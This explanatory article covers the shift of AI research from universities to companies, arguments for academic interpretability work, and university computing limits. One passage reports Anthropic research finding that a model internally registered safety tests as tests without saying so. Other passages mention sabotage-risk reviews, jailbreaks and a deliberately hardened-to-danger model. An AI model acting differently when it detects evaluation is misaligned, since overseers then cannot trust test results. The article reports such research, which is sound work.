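# Universities and Independent AI Research: Resources, Incentives, Access and the Case for Academic Understanding

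## How AI research moved from universities to companies

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers build machines that do things people need intelligence for, such as recognising a face or translating a letter, and study how those machines work. The field began in universities, which shared it with company laboratories for decades. Companies have built most of the leading systems since about 2014 and now build nearly all of them. Many researchers argue that universities are still needed to explain how the systems work and to test them without a commercial stake in the result, which companies are badly placed to do. Whether universities can do this depends on their money, computers, staff and access to the systems.

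### Who does the research and who pays

A university group usually consists of a professor with a few doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The university pays the professor's salary. The professor pays for most other things with grants, largely from government agencies such as the US National Science Foundation, and often with money from charities and companies. The group answers to the university, which decides whether the professor gets tenure (a permanent post), and to the funders and anonymous reviewers who judge its proposals and papers. It usually doesn't need a manager's approval to publish its results.

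FutureTech, an MIT research group whose topics include the influence of companies over AI research, is itself partly funded by companies. According to its disclosure in Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, its backers include Accenture, Microsoft and IBM, the philanthropic funder Good Ventures, the National Science Foundation, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which does defence research.

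An industry lab is a research group inside a company that builds or sells AI systems, such as Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The company pays for it with revenue or investors' money. Its researchers answer to managers, who can redirect a project or withhold a paper from publication.

Nonprofit research groups are funded by donations and grants, and answer to a board and, in practice, to their funders. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle is one of the few that train their own large models. Some groups do not stay purely nonprofit. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money for computers and staff.

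Taxpayers fund government institutes, which answer to ministers or officials. They include Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models, and the American national laboratories. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) cites Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore as precedents for new publicly backed AI institutions.

### What building a model involves

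Almost all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, very large formulas whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. To set the weights, a training program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the correct answer, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with the next example. For a language model, the first and usually most expensive stage of training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. Because nobody writes the finished rules by hand, a company can have every weight of its own model and still be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer.

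Training an AI model takes computing power, which researchers call compute. Most of it comes from graphics processors (GPUs), chips that were first designed for video games and are good at doing the same simple arithmetic many times at once.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large public database of AI models, uses a narrower definition that counts a model as frontier if it ranked in the top ten for training compute when it was released. This definition is easier to apply because outsiders can often estimate training compute even when the developer does not disclose it.

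### Toronto, 2012

Neural networks were mostly a university subject in the 1980s. In 1986 David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams of the University of California, San Diego, and Geoffrey Hinton of Carnegie Mellon University popularised backpropagation, the method researchers still use to work out how much each weight in a network contributed to an error. Companies also did research on neural networks, including AT&T's Bell Laboratories, where Yann LeCun and colleagues built networks that read handwritten digits. According to *Study*, Eastwood's article for MIT's business school, universities and companies split AI research fairly evenly until the early 2000s.

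By then most of the field preferred other methods, and Hinton, who had moved to the University of Toronto, was one of a small number of academics still working on neural networks. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a network with 60 million weights to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, using 1.2 million labelled examples. The correct category was missing from the network's five best guesses for 17.0% of test pictures, a considerably lower error rate than any earlier system had achieved. A variant won that year's ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Training took less than a week on two gaming graphics cards, which many computer science departments could have afforded.

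In 2013 Google bought the small firm that the three Toronto researchers had set up, and Facebook hired LeCun, by then a professor at New York University, to run a new AI laboratory. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up. These moves made commercial sense because deep neural networks generally improve with greater size and more training data, and large internet companies had the data and could pay for the machines.

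### The crossover

Until 2014, universities produced more notable machine-learning models each year than companies did, according to Klyman and colleagues. In 2023, companies produced 51 and universities 15. Klyman and colleagues wrote that by the end of 2024 no university in the world could build a frontier system on a par with industry's, and that companies had more than a thousand times as much compute.

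By 2017, companies were producing basic ideas as well as larger versions of academic ones. That year, researchers at Google Brain, a company lab, developed the transformer, the network design that underlies ChatGPT and most other language models. Klyman and colleagues also credit academics with inventing nearly all of AI's core technologies, which is too generous for the recent period.

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson documented the shift in *Science* in 2023, covering the inputs to AI research (data, skilled people and compute) and its outputs. At ten leading conferences, the share of papers with at least one company author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Companies' share of the largest models, by number of weights, rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. On 20 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems), companies working alone or with universities had the leading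 model 26% of the time in 2013 and 90% by 2022, according to the team's follow-up for Brookings.

Two of these measures are biased towards companies. A paper by nine professors and one Google engineer counts as an industry paper, and a benchmark record that a university shares with a company counts as industry's. The figure for the largest models is harder to dispute, and *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) also attributes almost all of the most compute-intensive training runs to industry.

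Universities and companies have not divided the work in AI as they have in medicine. There, Thompson told Eastwood, universities can look for new drug targets at reasonable cost, and pharmaceutical companies pay for the clinical trials. In AI, new abilities have to be added to an existing model as a whole, and companies own the models. The transformer also went from basic research into products almost at once, which left no intermediate stage for universities to work on.

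### Counting models

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them, universities built 1, companies and universities together built 5, and other organisations built 2. OpenAI accounted for 19, Google for 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba for 11. From 2014 to 2025, Google produced 191 notable models, while the two most prolific universities, Tsinghua and Stanford, produced 26 each.

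The exact numbers are uncertain. The full chapter gives 50 notable models for the United States and 30 for China in 2025, but the web summary, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), gives 59 and 35. Both rely on Epoch AI's database, and they may differ because staff keep adding new and historic models to it. No plausible revision would close a gap of 87 to 1.

What the gap means depends on what "notable" means. Epoch AI considers only models that somebody actually trained, and marks one as notable if it meets any of these conditions:

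- more than 5,000 citations (a shorter description on Epoch AI's site says 1,000);
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than a million monthly users;
- the best performance yet on a recognised benchmark or a comparable test;
- historical importance;
- equal notability in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

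Companies do best on the criteria of spending, users and records. The cost threshold also rises with their spending. Klyman and colleagues put the computing cost of Google's Gemini Ultra at almost $200 million, which by itself raises the threshold to nearly $2 million for everyone else. Universities can still qualify through citations or a record on a cheap benchmark, as they did 15 times in 2023.

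Epoch AI's count is good evidence of who can build and distribute large systems but poor evidence of who produces understanding. Its staff exclude *Scaling scaling laws with board games*, a paper on how performance changes with scale, because it used little compute, drew few citations and was not an attempt at a record. They also exclude *Theory of neural-analog reinforcement systems*, a founding text by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, because it is pure theory, though they accept that it is historically significant. A chatbot with two million users is counted even if nobody learns anything from it. A study that explains why a model fails or shows that a popular benchmark is broken cannot be counted, because it trains no new model.

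Epoch AI describes its coverage as most thorough for language and vision models and probably worse in specialised areas. Most AI models for scientific use come from academic and government institutions, according to another chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, although companies lead in large weather and climate models.

### Counting papers

Universities still write most of the research literature. The table sets the model count beside two counts of papers.

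| What is counted | Universities | Companies | Both together | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 1.1% | 91.6% | 5.3% | 2.1% |
| AI publications, 2024 (Stanford HAI) | 68.1% | 11.5% | no separate figure | 20.4% |
| AI preprints, 2025 (Maganur and Kejriwal) | 64.6% | 9.1% | 26.2% | no separate figure |

In the publications row, government institutions account for 12.4 of the 20.4 points under "Others", and nonprofits account for 4.6. The companies' share varies by country and is about a quarter in the United States.

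The last row comes from Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*. They collected preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review, and used a language model to sort them by the authors' employers. The number of AI preprints in their data rose from 12,520 in 2021 to 44,832 in 2025. The sectors' shares changed little. University-only papers made up 62% of the classified total in 2021 and 65% in 2025.

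Over a third of the 2025 papers had no usable affiliation, so the percentages above exclude them. Maganur and Kejriwal read 50 of these papers by hand and found that 62% came from universities alone and 30% were joint. Adding the missing papers in those proportions would lower the universities' share by about one percentage point.

Joint papers complicate any story of a clean split. They have grown in number and as a proportion of papers at leading conferences since 2017 and 2018, according to *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Maganur and Kejriwal wanted to know whether there are many of them or few, given that bigger teams are likelier to include both kinds of author by accident. If *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>I</sub> are the overall shares of university and company authors, a random team of *k* people contains at least one of each with probability

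1 − [(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *p*<sub>I</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup> − (1 − *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>I</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup>].

Maganur and Kejriwal divide the observed share of papers with both university and company authors by the share expected if teams formed at random. If 80% of authors worked at universities and 20% at companies, for example, a random team of four would be mixed 59% of the time. They average this probability across all papers to get the expected share. The ratio is well below one in every large subfield they examined, which they interpret as a continuing institutional divide. But random mixing is a severe standard, because people mostly write papers with colleagues who work nearby. The ratio for two universities would probably also be below one.

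Most papers have little influence, so it is useful to look at the most-cited ones. Stanford HAI lists the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year, and universities produced the most in every year from 2021 to 2024. Companies produced 17 in 2021, 19 in 2022 and 6 in 2024. The 6 must exclude joint work, because Google alone contributed to 7 of the 2024 papers. Citations also take years to build up, so the 2024 list may change. However, *Who is leading in AI?* notes that papers with company involvement received about twice as many citations as papers without. That is an average over all company papers from an earlier period, so it can be true even if companies now produce fewer of the most-cited papers.

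Companies also appear on a smaller share of conference papers than they did a few years ago. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined. The *Science* study's conference data stopped in 2020, around the peak, so they capture the rise but not the later decline.

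Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may have grown reluctant to publish the work closest to their products, and that what they still send to conferences may be essentially academic research by people with academic backgrounds. Their data is not enough to test this, since companies' share of papers at the five conferences could have fallen simply because universities submitted many more. The total number of papers rose from 6,616 in 2021 to 12,026 in 2024. The suggestion fits what companies have done with their models, since the developers of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 kept the training code private.

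## The case that universities are needed to understand AI

In Stanford HAI's *Three Reasons Why Universities are Crucial for Understanding AI* (2025), the Stanford physicist Surya Ganguli argues that universities should work to explain AI. He says AI engineering has advanced far beyond scientific understanding because companies focus on improving performance. Physicists and other academics already have tools suited to the problem. Universities also share what they learn, while companies that must earn a return have little reason to.

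Ganguli leads a project of this kind, with 17 principal investigators at 12 universities and money from the Simons Foundation, a private funder of basic science. Like most people who make the case for universities, Ganguli stands to gain if others accept it, so it is worth examining the argument step by step. It has four premises:

1. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, so even the developers do not adequately understand how the systems work.
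2. Society needs that understanding.
3. Companies will not produce enough of it, or will not share what they produce.
4. Universities can produce it and share it, and will.

People draw two conclusions from these premises. The strong conclusion is that society will not get the understanding it needs without universities. The weak conclusion is that universities add something other institutions do not. Ganguli's wording, "we have got to do it in academia", fits the strong conclusion. Proving it would require showing that companies, nonprofits and government institutes could not provide this understanding, separately or together. The weak conclusion requires only that universities have some advantage over these institutions. It is enough to justify some public spending on university AI research, but it doesn't settle how much.

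### What the makers do not know

Companies admit that having a model's weights does not let them explain its answers. Dario Amodei's 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* contrasts language models with a food delivery app, which lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he was describing his own company's products.

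Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the computations inside a trained network. Their main obstacle is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons (the units whose activity researchers can measure), so most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders, a technique from signal processing, find combinations of neurons that each match a single concept, such as genres of music that express discontent. Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million of these concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more. If so, the researchers had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Sonnet.

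The weak word in this premise is "adequately," because people understand many things in principle but not in detail, including economies and snowflakes, two of Amodei's own examples. Physicists understand snowflakes rather well, though nobody can predict the exact shape of one. AI researchers also have some general principles, the best known of which are scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a network's performance will improve as its size, data and compute increase. A developer who can forecast a model's performance before training it understands something about it.

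In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, Ganguli (2026) uses a standard of understanding from the physicist Richard Feynman, who suggested that people understand a system if they can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. If the only way to predict the flow of water were to solve the equations by computer, nobody would claim to understand water. Physicists have exact solutions for special cases and a series of increasingly simple but less accurate approximations, and they know which approximation suits which question. Running a neural network is like solving the equations by computer, because it produces the answer without explaining it.

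By this standard, researchers understand average performance fairly well but individual failures badly. Computer scientists have known for more than a decade that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can make a network mislabel it. Ganguli writes that nobody has solved this problem and that language models have a version of it. The premise therefore holds for particular behaviours, which are what most people worry about. It is also the least disputed of the four, since the head of an AI company and an academic critic of AI companies agree on it.

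### Whether testing is enough

Society relies on many things that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain, but they could see its effects on patients. Engineers could treat AI the same way, by testing systems thoroughly and using the ones that pass. Ganguli partly agrees, conceding that someone who wants a new drug or a mathematical proof only has to check that the drug works or the proof is correct, and that human understanding helps but isn't strictly necessary.

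Testing a system from the outside works only if the system behaves the same way in use. Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, a language model can sometimes recognise that it is undergoing a safety test. Amodei compares testing a model for deceit from the outside with asking people whether they are terrorists, which may yield some information but is obviously unreliable.

The best evidence on this point comes from a company, Anthropic, whose *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way of turning a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text, into English. The researchers made three copies of a model and left the first unchanged as the source of the activations. They trained the second to turn an activation into a written explanation, and the third to reconstruct the activation from that explanation alone. Both trained copies scored higher when the reconstruction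 was closer to the original, which rewarded explanations that carried the information in the activation.

Anthropic then applied the method to its own safety tests. One test measures whether Claude will do something destructive, such as deleting important files, while it writes code. In 16% of cases, the explanations contained signs that the model had registered the situation as a test, though its visible output never mentioned this. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary conversations with customers who had agreed to share their data.

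The explanations behind these percentages sometimes include invented details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes instead of trusting single statements. But random inventions should be as common in customers' conversations as in tests, so the gap between 26% and 1% probably reflects a real difference. If it does, a good result on a safety test is weaker evidence than it looks, and finding out how much weaker requires looking inside the model.

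Amodei gives other reasons for wanting explanations. The law requires lenders to explain some mortgage decisions, so they can't use models that nobody can explain for those decisions. Developers can discover jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, only by trying them. Biologists get accurate predictions about proteins from AI without learning much biology. Each of these needs is for an answer to a specific question about a specific model. A complete theory of how neural networks think would be a larger and much less certain project, and the practical need for it is harder to show.

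### What companies study and what they share

The doubt about companies rests mainly on their incentives. In Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), the institute's directors, John Etchemendy, James Landay and Fei-Fei Li, and their colleague Christopher Manning argue that open science is a public good, meaning knowledge that benefits everyone. A company that pays for such knowledge bears the whole cost, and its competitors benefit for free unless it keeps the results secret. The four say companies are keeping results secret, and mention Google DeepMind's six-month embargoes on some papers.

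Yet companies do study the insides of their models, and they have commercial reasons to. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, Anthropic used its new method to help find the training data responsible. Amodei also hopes to sell explanations to industries that must justify their decisions, and he invites competitors to spend more on interpretability if they don't want Anthropic to have that market.

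Companies also do some of this work and publish it. In 2025, Anthropic released software that partly reveals the steps an open-weight model took to reach an output (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). A year later it released the code for natural language autoencoders, with trained versions for several open models. It also published the results on safety tests, although they were awkward for Anthropic, which runs such tests before it releases a model.

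A more defensible version of the premise is that companies decide which questions to ask. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Chesterman and Loy of the National University of Singapore cite a study by Ilan Strauss and colleagues. The study found that corporate safety research concentrates on the period before release, including testing and alignment (making a model act as its developers intend). Problems that appear once a model is in use, such as bias, receive less support. Chesterman and Loy add that research on rare diseases and on languages with little digital text will always struggle to compete for company money with projects that sell.

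Company researchers can also abandon a line of work when it stops looking useful. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer networks. It would instead work on problems that bear directly on the safety of very advanced AI and measure its progress on concrete tasks. David Bau responded in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) with a story about Venetian glass. Around 1600, the glassmakers of Murano were grinding lenses for spectacles, a practical and very valuable trade. Galileo, a professor of mathematics, used Murano glass to build a telescope and impressed Venetian senators by showing them distant ships. Then he pointed it at the sky, where nobody had a practical reason to look, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

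Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory at Northeastern University, wants researchers to use AI in the same spirit, as the first intelligence that people can take apart, and to ask what thinking is. A reader objected that Galileo was not idle, since he already cared about whether the Earth goes round the Sun, and Bau revised the essay to say so. The story fits the weak conclusion, because a professor took a commercial product and asked a question that its makers had no reason to ask. But Galileo could buy glass and grind his own lenses, while a professor today cannot buy the weights of a leading closed model.

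The DeepMind team's decision is poor evidence that commercial pressure drives out basic science, because the team gave other reasons. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and learned less than it had hoped, and it urged academics to change course too. Some company researchers also pursue basic science. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends trying to understand neural networks fully, came from a researcher on OpenAI's circuit sparsity project. That project trains networks with very few connections so that people can follow what they compute.

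The strongest reason to doubt companies is that outsiders cannot check much of what they report. Anyone with enough computing power can test Anthropic's method by running its code on an open-weight model, but outsiders need Anthropic's permission to repeat the measurements on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic may well have reported those measurements accurately, but readers have to trust a company that sells the model.

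### Academic, independent and open

People who argue for universities often treat three properties of research as if they were the same. Research is academic if the people doing it work for a university, with its arrangements for tenure, teaching and peer review. It is independent if the developer of the AI system being studied does not employ the researchers and cannot suppress their findings. It is open if other people can see the results and enough of the data, code and model to check them. Three existing kinds of researcher show how easily research can have some of these properties without the others.

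| Who does the research | Academic | Independent | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenured professor with company funding | Yes | Partly: the company cannot dismiss the professor but can end the funding | Usually, unless the contract limits publication |
| METR, testing an OpenAI model under a confidentiality agreement | No | Partly: OpenAI does not employ the testers but had to approve their post | Partly: METR published results, but some information stayed confidential |
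| Anthropic, publishing interpretability research on Claude | No | No | Partly: the code is public and Claude's weights are not |

Tenure protects a professor's job, but not the research group if a company funds the laboratory. The company usually has no say over what the professor writes, but it can decline to renew the grant, and the doctoral students who depend on the grant know this. The professor may also have signed a contract that delays publication, or may never release the code.

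METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, received a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol for its evaluation, along with access to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers (METR, 2026). In exchange for sensitive information, METR agreed to let OpenAI's communications and legal staff review and approve its post, and it disclosed this at the top. The testers were outsiders with no stake in the product, but they were not fully independent by the definition above because OpenAI could have blocked what they wrote.

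The confidentiality also had a benefit. Earlier in 2026 METR reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its published review discusses the redactions in the public version, so readers learned something about material they could not see. A professor who insisted on complete openness would probably have had to work from the redacted copy. Any institution that examines closed models has to choose how much openness to give up for access to secret material.

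Companies, not just universities, have contributed to openness in AI. The Stanford HAI directors' list of open tools used to build modern AI includes TensorFlow and PyTorch, which came from Google and Facebook. Universities are also subject to outside power. Chesterman and Loy note that the US government has used research funding to put political pressure on universities, and warn that other governments may do the same.

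Companies can be open, and nonprofits can be independent of developers. University researchers are unusual in often having a fair amount of both openness and independence, as well as permanent jobs that let them spend ten years on a question. This supports the weak conclusion. It also means that a university group with company money and a restrictive contract may offer the public less than a well-funded nonprofit.

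### Whether universities can do the work

Ganguli argues that physicists have the right tools for understanding neural networks because they have spent decades on the mathematics of systems with many interacting parts. In a piece of glass or metal, interactions among billions of particles produce properties that no single particle has. Similarly, the billions of weights in a neural network change together during training and produce abilities that nobody programmed in.

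One argument that needs no supercomputer shows how the tools help. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error, much like a ball rolling downhill on a landscape where height represents error. On a hilly two-dimensional landscape, the ball often gets stuck in a high valley, and researchers once expected neural networks to get stuck in the same way. Suppose, as a crude model, that at any flat spot each of *N* directions curves upwards with probability *p*, independently of the others. The spot is a valley only if every direction curves upwards, which has probability *p*<sup>*N*</sup>. If *p* is 0.9, this probability is 81% in two dimensions but less than one in 10<sup>45</sup> in a thousand dimensions. Large networks have billions of dimensions, so nearly every flat spot has a way down, except near the bottom, where *p* is very close to 1. Ganguli thinks this may explain much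 of why training works at all.

Companies can bring in the methods of physics by hiring physicists, though. Ganguli counts scaling laws among the successes of physical thinking, and the 2020 paper that made them famous came largely from OpenAI. Jared Kaplan, one of its main authors, was a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University who went on to help found Anthropic.

Amodei also thinks that universities can contribute, because interpretability resembles basic science and many parts of it need little computing power. He is less sure that they will, and in a footnote he complains of cultural resistance to mechanistic interpretability in academia. He mentions reports that a leading conference rejected a popular workshop on the subject for reasons that looked like pretexts. He presents this as hearsay, but tenure does leave professors free to ignore a new subject as well as to take it up.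 Chesterman and Loy add that universities have for years judged researchers by counting papers and citations, which is a poor way to encourage ten-year projects.

Academic scepticism is useful for checking claims about AI. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with people in universities and leading companies about AI that automates AI research. Academics described a sceptical culture, shaped by decades of broken promises and by peer review that rewards criticism. Some participants said that company labs answer to investors and therefore have a reason to exaggerate. However, company researchers had first-hand experience of accelerating progress, and scepticism doesn't make up for academics having seen less of the evidence.

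A more practical difficulty is that universities have less money and equipment than industry. According to Stanford HAI's work on academia's role in public-sector AI, many industry models are more than 50 times larger than academic ones. OpenAI cited a similar limit when it prepared to release gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Its staff deliberately retrained a model to be as dangerous as possible, to learn what a malicious user might achieve. OpenAI asked outside experts to review this method rather than repeat the experiment because, it said, few people outside the major labs have the infrastructure and expertise to do so. The experts' comments led to changes. OpenAI has an interest in this judgement because it decides who tests its models, but secrecy cannot have been the main obstacle, since it was about to give the models away.

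Nonprofits and government institutes might fill the gap. They can offer engineers better salaries than universities do and start testing a new model within days, while doctoral students also have to finish a thesis. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that donations are too unpredictable and too small to support enough outside testing, and proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund. This would steady the income but again raise the question of who controls the testers. Government institutes have steadier funding but answer to ministers, whose priorities change.

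Every institution that studies AI depends on funders. That is a reason to want several kinds of institution, so that a finding unwelcome to one funder can still come from researchers who depend on another. This argument supports including universities, but it doesn't make them indispensable.

Universities come closest to being indispensable in training researchers, since nonprofits, government institutes and companies all recruit from their doctoral programmes. They face some competition even there, as participants in a fellowship programme at Anthropic led the project that produced its circuit-tracing software. The Stanford HAI directors admit that universities lack the computers, data and software engineers to train enough experts in large models, and call this a market failure of universities.

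### What advocates want universities to become

As a remedy, the directors propose what they call team science, in which research centres based in universities and linked across continents would share leadership, data, computing power, models and professional staff. Academics from several disciplines would work alongside software engineers, as they do in companies, and students would learn by joining these large teams. The centres would keep their data and models open.

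Chesterman and Loy think that universities "should not — indeed cannot — compete at the technological frontier". They want to protect academic authority, meaning universities' recognised capacity to produce, evaluate and validate knowledge independently of political or commercial power. They see three ways to keep it. Universities can judge the quality of research, which matters more when AI can write plausible papers in large numbers. They can curate knowledge by recording where data came from, how a model was trained and what part AI played in a result. They can also act as a counterweight to companies by auditing the models that scientists use and scrutinising companies' claims.

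Much of this concerns the use of AI in every field of research, and would be worth doing even if neural networks were fully understood. It is incomplete as a plan for understanding AI because, as Chesterman and Loy themselves observe, academics lack the means to inspect or reproduce the systems companies build. Academic auditors can therefore judge a company's published reasoning but can do little about what the company left out.

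*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), by Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes a position between these two. Konwinski writes that the frontier has outgrown any single university. He wants universities, companies and public bodies to form a research commons that gives independent researchers state-of-the-art models and frontier-scale computing. The commons would still have less money than the largest company labs, which spend billions of dollars on a new model, and Konwinski hopes this would push it towards ideas they overlook. Companies would have to contribute, and a panel of AAAI (2025), the main scientific society for AI, asked whether partnerships between universities and companies would create too great a conflict of interest. The panel left the question open.

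The two sides agree in part. Chesterman and Loy accept that a consortium of universities might manage what one university cannot, and they praise Masakhane, a network of researchers who build language tools for African languages. They want such groups to pursue questions that companies neglect, whereas the Stanford directors also want universities to train people to build large models.

The resources universities need depend on what they want to understand. A professor who wants to know how a network stores a fact can study a small open-weight model on modest equipment. Studying how abilities emerge while a large model trains requires either the model's training data and intermediate versions, which companies rarely release, or enough computing power to train one from scratch. Checking whether Claude really registers a quarter of its programming problems as tests requires access to Claude's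 activations, which a university can't obtain with its own computers.

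## How much computing power academics have and what it rules out

University researchers run most of their larger AI experiments on clusters, which are groups of linked computers with GPUs. The Kempner Institute at Harvard, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, has one of the largest at an American university. It has 1,144 Nvidia GPUs, including 424 H200s and 384 H100s, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). In October 2026 Harvard was considering spending about $25 million on a second cluster of roughly the same size, open to the whole university. Bernardo Sabatini, the institute's co-director, called the sum a "significant investment for academia".

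Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate it spends $25 million about every six hours.

### Harvard's cluster and the companies' data centres

Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total peak speed. Stanford HAI estimates from Epoch AI's data that the world had 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Harvard's cluster is about 1/15,000 of that. The total is approximate because Epoch AI infers it from chip companies' revenue and analysts' reports. Epoch AI's later *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025 and about 16 million were running, which leaves Harvard's share much the same.

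The largest site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, about 1,300 times that of the Kempner cluster. Oracle runs a site with just over a million H100-equivalents for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, and Amazon runs one with 818,000 for Anthropic in Indiana.

Comparing these sites with a university cluster exaggerates the gap in research computing, because companies also use their chips to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute that year went to research and training. That half is still more than 700 times what the Kempner Institute has.

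Most universities have much less than Harvard. Australian universities average 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users of their research computing services, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025). Most are A100s, an older chip about a third as fast as the H100. In the survey for *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a professor at an American liberal arts college reported having no cluster, only four gaming cards in a desktop computer. A Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s through a public programme.

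### How long a training run would take

Researchers measure the size of a training run in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. The time a run takes follows from a short formula, in which 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day:

days = training operations ÷ (number of GPUs × operations per second each × share of peak achieved × 86,400)

An H100 can do at most 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, the figure behind the estimates in *Largest AI Data Center*. It manages about half as many, 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup>, on the more precise 16-bit numbers common in training. No real run reaches the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. If 1,100 H100s achieve 40% of it, the cluster performs

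1,100 × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a day.

Training a small research model might take 10<sup>23</sup> operations. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token (a word or piece of a word), that is enough to train a model with 7 billion weights on about 2.4 trillion tokens. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations is close to the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The largest run from 2025 that Epoch AI knows of, which produced Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

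| Training run | Operations | 4 H100s | 96 H100s | 1,100 H100s | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small research model | 10<sup>23</sup> | 2 years | 30 days | 2.7 days | 3 minutes |
| Close to GPT-4's scale | 10<sup>25</sup> | 200 years | 8 years | 266 days | 5 hours |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 10,000 years | 417 years | 36 years | 10 days |

The last column is only a theoretical minimum, since it assumes that SpaceXAI could use the whole site for one run without losing efficiency. The column for 1,100 H100s is also unrealistic, because no research group gets the whole Kempner cluster. The institute's standard rules limit each user to 16 GPUs at once and each account, which several people may share, to 96. A group with 96 GPUs would need a month to train the small model, and one student with 16 would need six months.

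The assumption of 40% is reasonable, but reaching 40% takes skill. When Khandelwal and colleagues trained models with default settings, the runs took about six times as long as they would have at the chips' specified speed. Choosing the best settings made training 4.3 times faster on average. They used one machine at a time, so they did not measure the delays added by spreading a run over a hundred machines.

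The operation counts for closed models are also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations for Claude Opus 4, but labels the figure speculative and thinks anything from 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> is likely. Harvard's cluster would need about 4 to 15 years to train the model. Even four years would be too long, because the model would be obsolete before it was finished.

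Harvard's planned purchase would cut the time it would need to train Grok 4 from 36 years to 18. But the compute that companies use to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, doubling a university's cluster makes up for about five months of growth.

### What a typical academic can use

In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions, about 60% of them doctoral students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time. The best-equipped could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% could use H100s, then Nvidia's newest data-centre chip, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Buying can cost universities less than renting. A machine with eight A100s cost under $200,000, while reserving an equivalent one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

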